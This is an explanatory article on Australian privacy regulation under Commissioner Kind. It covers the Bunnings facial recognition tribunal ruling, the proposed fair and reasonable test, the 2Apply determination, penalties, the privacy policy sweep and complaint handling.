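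Kind did not appeal. She announced her decision in an OAIC statement, which Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision* dates to 5 March 2026. She gave no reason, but she could have appealed only on a point of law, and the tribunal had disagreed with her mostly about the facts. She told retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light", and said it confirmed "a high bar" for facial recognition. "A high bar" is a fair description of the test, but it plays down her defeat, since the tribunal had overturned her central finding in the first case where anyone challenged it.

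### The response to the ruling

Schneider welcomed the decision and accepted the criticism of Bunnings' signs, processes and privacy policy, InDaily reported. The decision overturned the main rule in Kind's November 2024 determination less than 15 months after she published it, and privacy advocates lost a precedent they valued. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2024) had praised the determination for "clearly setting the rules for all businesses".

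In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Vladimirova argued that consent could become symbolic. If a shop can scan people without asking, she wrote, workplaces and schools can use the same logic, with only a story about risk supported by personal statements. This understates what Bunnings had to prove, because the tribunal also looked at how the company had chosen the system, what other measures it had considered, and case studies of the system in use. But her worry about the direction of the law is reasonable, because Bunnings won on consent even though it had never done a formal risk assessment.

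By September 2026 the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths were running trials of facial recognition, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). They may find it harder to rely on the Bunnings ruling, because the tribunal found Bunnings' security environment "significantly different from that of most other retailers", and Kind had already singled out supermarkets as places people cannot easily avoid.

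The OAIC revised its guidance on 29 July 2026 to take account of the ruling, explaining the two exceptions in detail and using Bunnings as a worked example. The OAIC now accepts that a shop may scan everyone to deal with very serious unlawful activity, such as repeated theft, violence and abuse, but not less serious activity that involves neither violence nor repeated misconduct. It warns that a system that is only partly effective may be disproportionate, which is the reasoning Kind used against Kmart. Signs must state specifically that facial recognition is in use and why, and shops should generally delete the data of people who do not match as soon as they have been checked.

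When she announced the changes, Kind said Australian law required "a precautionary approach". The OAIC cited survey results showing that the share of Australians who consider facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks had risen from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026.

Bunnings plans to start using facial recognition again in early 2027, beginning in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that privacy experts have called the national rollout a dangerous precedent. The tribunal's ruling does not automatically cover the new stores, because the evidence came from Victoria and New South Wales between 2018 and 2021. Under the OAIC's guidance, Bunnings can assess similar stores together, but it should record why it considers them similar and separately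 assess any that differ in important ways.

The tribunal expects to hear Kmart's case at about the same time. Kmart's position looks weaker than Bunnings' was, because it mainly wanted to stop refund fraud and it stored the faces of people who had done nothing suspicious. Its best argument may be that it was protecting its staff, since some people on its watchlist had been violent or threatening when seeking refunds.

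## What new law does she want, and how does she enforce the present one?

Kind wants Parliament to require organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, even when the person has consented. The government included this requirement in draft legislation on 31 August 2026, nearly three years after agreeing to it in principle. In the meantime, she has to enforce the existing Privacy Act, and she has read the word "fair" in Australian Privacy Principle 3 broadly. Her office has also begun issuing fines without going to court and has decided to investigate fewer complaints from individuals.

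### The trouble with consent

Kind argues that consent, which is supposed to give people control over their information, now enables bad practice. In her view, people tick a box to get a service they need, and the company treats the tick as permission for whatever its privacy policy describes. In her May 2026 keynote, published by the OAIC, she complained about shops that want an email address for a receipt, after-school clubs that require an app, and supermarket loyalty schemes that ask for a date of birth.

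The evidence that people lack a choice is mixed. At the launch of Deloitte's 2024 privacy index, Kind cited its finding that 50% of respondents were choosing not to buy something because the organisation wanted information they were uncomfortable sharing. That was up from 35% a year earlier, according to the speech on the OAIC website. Those people had a choice, but giving up a purchase is much easier than giving up a rental application when the next agent may ask for the same documents. Consent probably works worst for services people can't do without.

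### How a fair and reasonable test would work

The proposal comes from the Attorney-General's Department's review of the Privacy Act, which the government published in February 2023. The test would be objective, so a company could not pass it just by sincerely believing that it was behaving well. The review suggested seven factors for judging whether an organisation had collected, used or disclosed information fairly and reasonably:

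- whether people would reasonably expect it;
- how much information is involved, of what kind, and how sensitive it is;
- whether the organisation reasonably needs it for its functions;
- the risk of unjustified harm;
- whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit;
- the child's best interests, if the information is about a child; and
- the objects of the Act.

Every business and agency that the Act covers would have to meet the test. Most small businesses would not have to meet it unless Parliament also removed their exemption. Under the review's proposal, consent could not override the test.

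Suppose a supermarket asks loyalty scheme members for their date of birth so it can send them a birthday voucher, and its terms also let it sell their ages to advertisers. At present, a valid consent would generally allow the sale. Under the new test, even if members had ticked a box to consent, the supermarket would have to explain why it needs the year of birth to send a voucher and why a shopper would expect it to pass the information on.

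The review also proposed exceptions to the new test. One would cover the situations in which the Act already allows organisations to collect sensitive information without consent, including the two that Bunnings relied on. If Parliament adopted that exception, the test would not give Kind another way to challenge the kind of facial recognition that the tribunal allowed.

The main difficulty for businesses is predicting the result. A company can check whether it has a record of someone's consent, but it cannot look up whether seven unweighted factors favour it. Even Kind and the tribunal disagreed on all three tests when they applied them to Bunnings. Guidance and decided cases would reduce the uncertainty, though the first companies to be investigated would bear much of the burden.

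Another objection is that the test is paternalistic, because it might stop a company from doing something its customers want. This seems less serious to me, since well-informed customers expect what they have knowingly asked for, and their expectations are one of the test's factors.

### The "best interests" dispute

The government agreed to the test in principle in September 2023 but left it out of the first set of amendments, which Parliament passed in late 2024. Kind called those amendments "a welcome step" in the Deloitte speech and said her office was eagerly awaiting the second set.

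In August 2025 the Productivity Commission's interim report on data and digital technology suggested letting businesses comply with the Act by achieving good outcomes for people, for instance by acting in their best interests, instead of following the detailed rules. In her keynote, Kind described this as "scrapping all APPs" and replacing them with a defence. That slightly overstates the proposal, because the new route would have been optional. But a business that chose it would no longer have had to follow many of the existing rules, including those on consent.

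Kind thought the defence would be unworkable at best. She found it hard to imagine how an organisation could show a regulator that it was acting in people's best interests without giving them the basic controls the Act already requires. She also doubted that many organisations would risk relying on the defence. At worst, she feared it would lead to underinvestment in privacy, many more data breaches and less power for consumers.

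These predictions are in tension, because a defence that nobody dares to use can't do much damage. Both could come true if careful companies kept to the old rules while careless ones used the defence as an excuse after something went wrong. The regulator would then have to argue about each customer's interests in the cases where companies had the weakest records.

The Commission dropped the idea in its final report of December 2025 and supported a fair and reasonable test. Kind welcomed this, though she said the Commission and the government still differed on how to build the test into the Act.

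### The draft legislation of August 2026

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland released the draft with a consultation paper. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), the test is meant to ensure that companies "can no longer justify collecting more information than they need" or use it for purposes Australians would never expect. Those aims match two of the review's factors, need and expectation.

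The government also proposed:

- a right to ask large digital platforms, such as social media and search companies, to destroy personal information;
- stronger standards for consent, without hidden terms or take-it-or-leave-it conditions; and
- limits on trading in personal information, such as shopping habits or location data, without clear permission.

This combination is close to what Kind had been asking for. She has never wanted to abolish consent, and in May she called agency, choice and control "inherent features of fairness and reasonableness". The draft would make consent harder to obtain and insufficient by itself. The erasure right is narrower. It is aimed at large platforms and would not obviously help someone who wanted a real estate agent to delete old payslips.

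Some businesses wanted the law loosened. According to an OAIC brief, Bunnings had called for reform to let stores use facial recognition widely. Large technology companies had already told the Productivity Commission that strong enforcement might hold back AI. Like Kind, Rowland argued that the changes would be good for business because they would build trust.

The government gave people less than three weeks to comment on how the measures would work in practice, and submissions closed on 18 September 2026. The test will not bind anyone until Parliament passes it.

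Kind has had more direct influence over the rules for children, because the 2024 amendments required the OAIC to write a Children's Online Privacy Code. Under the draft her office published for consultation, online services could collect only the information they strictly needed to provide the service, unless the child turned on further collection. The draft would also ban bundled tick-boxes and guilt-tripping buttons such as "no thanks, I prefer a boring version". Parents and children could ask a service to delete information, and it would have 30 days to do so.

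The draft code also makes the child's best interests the primary consideration. This is consistent with her opposition to the Productivity Commission's idea of letting businesses meet a best-interests duty instead of the privacy rules, because the code's duty applies in addition to those rules.

She hopes that the code will eventually also change services for adults. In the keynote she made what she called a "speculative argument" that companies will find the redesigned services commercially viable, and that children who grow up with them will trust them more. Nobody can test this yet, and companies may run one design for children and keep the old one for everyone else.

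### What "fair" already means: the 2Apply case

While waiting for the new test, Kind has been exploring how broadly the existing wording applies. APP 3.5 says organisations may collect personal information only by "lawful and fair means". In a determination published in April 2026 on 2Apply, a platform for rental applications, she decided whether the design of an online form can be unfair.

She borrowed a concept from the UK's privacy regulator, "online choice architecture", meaning the way a website presents information and choices. Good design can protect people, for example by turning security settings on by default. Kind identified two harmful practices in 2Apply's form:

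- **Confirmshaming** uses emotive language to make people feel guilty or embarrassed about refusing. Her illustration was an airline that makes customers without travel insurance click "I am willing to take the risk" when a plain "No" would do.
- **Biased framing** plays up the benefits of one option or the downsides of another. A website might say that sharing more information will bring a more personalised service, which may be true, and leave out the risks.

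She says both practices "clearly contravene" APP 3.5 when they push people into handing over more information. She also examined whether the platform met APP 3's separate requirement to collect only what it reasonably needs, and took into account how little power renters have in the housing market.

This makes APP 3.5 much more useful against manipulative websites, without new legislation. But "fair means" is about how a company gets information. A company could collect it through a neutral form and still use it in a way most people would find unfair. Other principles limit that use, but mostly on the basis of purpose, expectation and consent. The proposed test would let Kind assess directly whether the use itself was fair. She said in the keynote that 2Apply's practices would fail that test as well.

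### Penalties and the pace of enforcement

The OAIC won its first court penalty in October 2025, when the Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay $5.8 million over a cyberattack in February 2022 that affected more than 223,000 people. Of this, $4.2 million was for failing to take the reasonable steps APP 11 requires to protect their information. The rest was $800,000 for failing to assess the breach properly and $800,000 for telling the OAIC about it too late.

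Kind highlighted the failures Justice Halley found: inadequate testing, insufficient training and underpowered tools. She took this to mean that security needs "actual resourcing, not aspirational statements". She contrasted the case with her determination on Vinomofo, an online wine seller, where she mainly blamed a business culture that did not value customers' privacy.

The penalty was the first a court had imposed under the Act. It was fairly small, at about $26 for each person affected, and none of it went to them. Parliament raised the maximum penalties after the attack, so later cases could cost companies far more. The case is weak evidence that Kind has toughened enforcement, because the OAIC filed it in November 2023, before she arrived. The lawsuits against Medibank in 2024 and Optus in 2025, both over large data breaches, are better evidence.

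Her office can still be very slow. In June 2026 it found that Optus had failed to protect customers who had asked for their phone numbers not to be listed in the White Pages directory. The conduct ran from October 2015 to September 2019 (Telecompaper, *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*), and the investigation began in 2021 (So, 2026, *Optus found to have violated individuals’ privacy in White Pages listing*). A customer whose details appeared in 2015 waited more than ten years for a finding, though Kind inherited most of that delay.

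### The privacy policy sweep and the first notices

Parliament's 2024 amendments gave the OAIC some quicker tools. It can now seek court penalties for breaches that are not serious. For certain lesser breaches, it can issue a compliance notice, which tells an organisation what it must fix, or an infringement notice, which describes an alleged breach and sets an amount to pay. The OAIC's *Infringement notices* explains that the recipient can pay instead of going to court, and that the OAIC may sue if it doesn't. According to McCullough Robertson's *Privacy enforcement in Australia* (2025), this lowers the regulator's costs and leaves the recipient to decide whether to accept or challenge the notice.

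The amendments also gave the OAIC powers of entry, search and seizure, and allowed it to hold public inquiries if the minister approves or directs them. Kind said her office was keen to use its "full range of regulatory tools", according to *OAIC's privacy sweep highlights new enforcement powers, in-person data collection concerns*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

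In the first week of January 2026, her office, the OAIC, began its first compliance sweep, a review of the privacy policies of businesses that collect information face to face. *Privacy compliance sweep to put privacy policies under the spotlight* cites as examples estate agents who ask for phone numbers at open houses and car rental companies that hand customers long forms. The other sectors were pharmacies, licensed venues, car dealers, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers, according to the National Law Review.

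The office reviewed 60 businesses, and Kind said in May that a "significant proportion" had not complied. The office chose them by size and location, paying particular attention to high-profile or high-risk ones, including some that had already had a data breach (Crotty, 2026, *Agencies on notice as privacy watchdog cracks down on personal data handling*). Because the sample was not random, the results cannot show how common bad policies are across the economy.

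Many of the faults were basic. Policies explained in-person collection poorly, or used vague or legalistic language that gave customers little information. Crotty reported that one estate agent's policy mentioned collecting information through conversations with its representatives, but not that it collected information at open houses or why.

On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time. A large company could easily afford even the $66,000 maximum, which is about 1% of what Australian Clinical Labs paid, but it is a serious sum for an estate agent. The OAIC also does not have to spend years in court to get it.

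The notices came about eleven months after the sweep began, though, which is a long time for a review of published documents. Those are much easier to check than how a company actually handles data. A business can also have an excellent privacy policy and ignore it, so the new powers will help Kind much less with AI training and other internal practices.

### Who investigates the individual complaint?

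In March 2026 Kind decided that her office, the OAIC, would investigate fewer individual complaints and concentrate on systemic harm. Before she arrived, the OAIC had asked for more discretion over which complaints it investigates in its submission to the Privacy Act review.

There is a good case for the change. Her small office receives around a thousand notifications of data breaches a year. A determination against a rental platform can improve the form for every future applicant, which settling one renter's complaint may not do. People also can't complain about practices they can't see. Kind gave the example of tracking pixels, small pieces of code that can send another company data on what someone does on a website.

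But demand is rising as the office steps back. Kind said in the May keynote that privacy complaints were up 30% year on year, and the OAIC (2026) also reported growing demand in its annual report for the year to June 2026. Kind called the queue "a measure of systemic non-compliance" and of companies' failure to resolve disputes themselves, though complaints may have risen because people know more about their rights.

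Her office's 2026 survey suggests that companies handle complaints badly. It found that 64% of Australians had been concerned in the past year about how an organisation handled their information. Of those, 52% had not raised the concern, most often because they thought it would make no difference. Only 9% of those who complained said the organisation had resolved the issue to their satisfaction, or roughly one in 23 of everyone who had a concern.

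Kind wants to make organisations do more of the work of handling complaints. She argues that APP 1 already requires them to have proper systems for this, and said that upcoming determinations would put more weight on that requirement. She also wants Australia to adopt a law like Britain's new one, which requires organisations to acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, investigate it without undue delay and tell the complainant the outcome.

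Until that happens, people whose complaints the OAIC declines to investigate have few good options. Since June 2025 a new law has let them sue for a serious invasion of privacy, but only if the other side acted intentionally or recklessly. A lawsuit can also cost more than the person could hope to win, while complaining to the OAIC is free. Someone whose estate agent carelessly lost a copy of their passport would probably not have a case under this law, and would have to depend on the agent to put things right.
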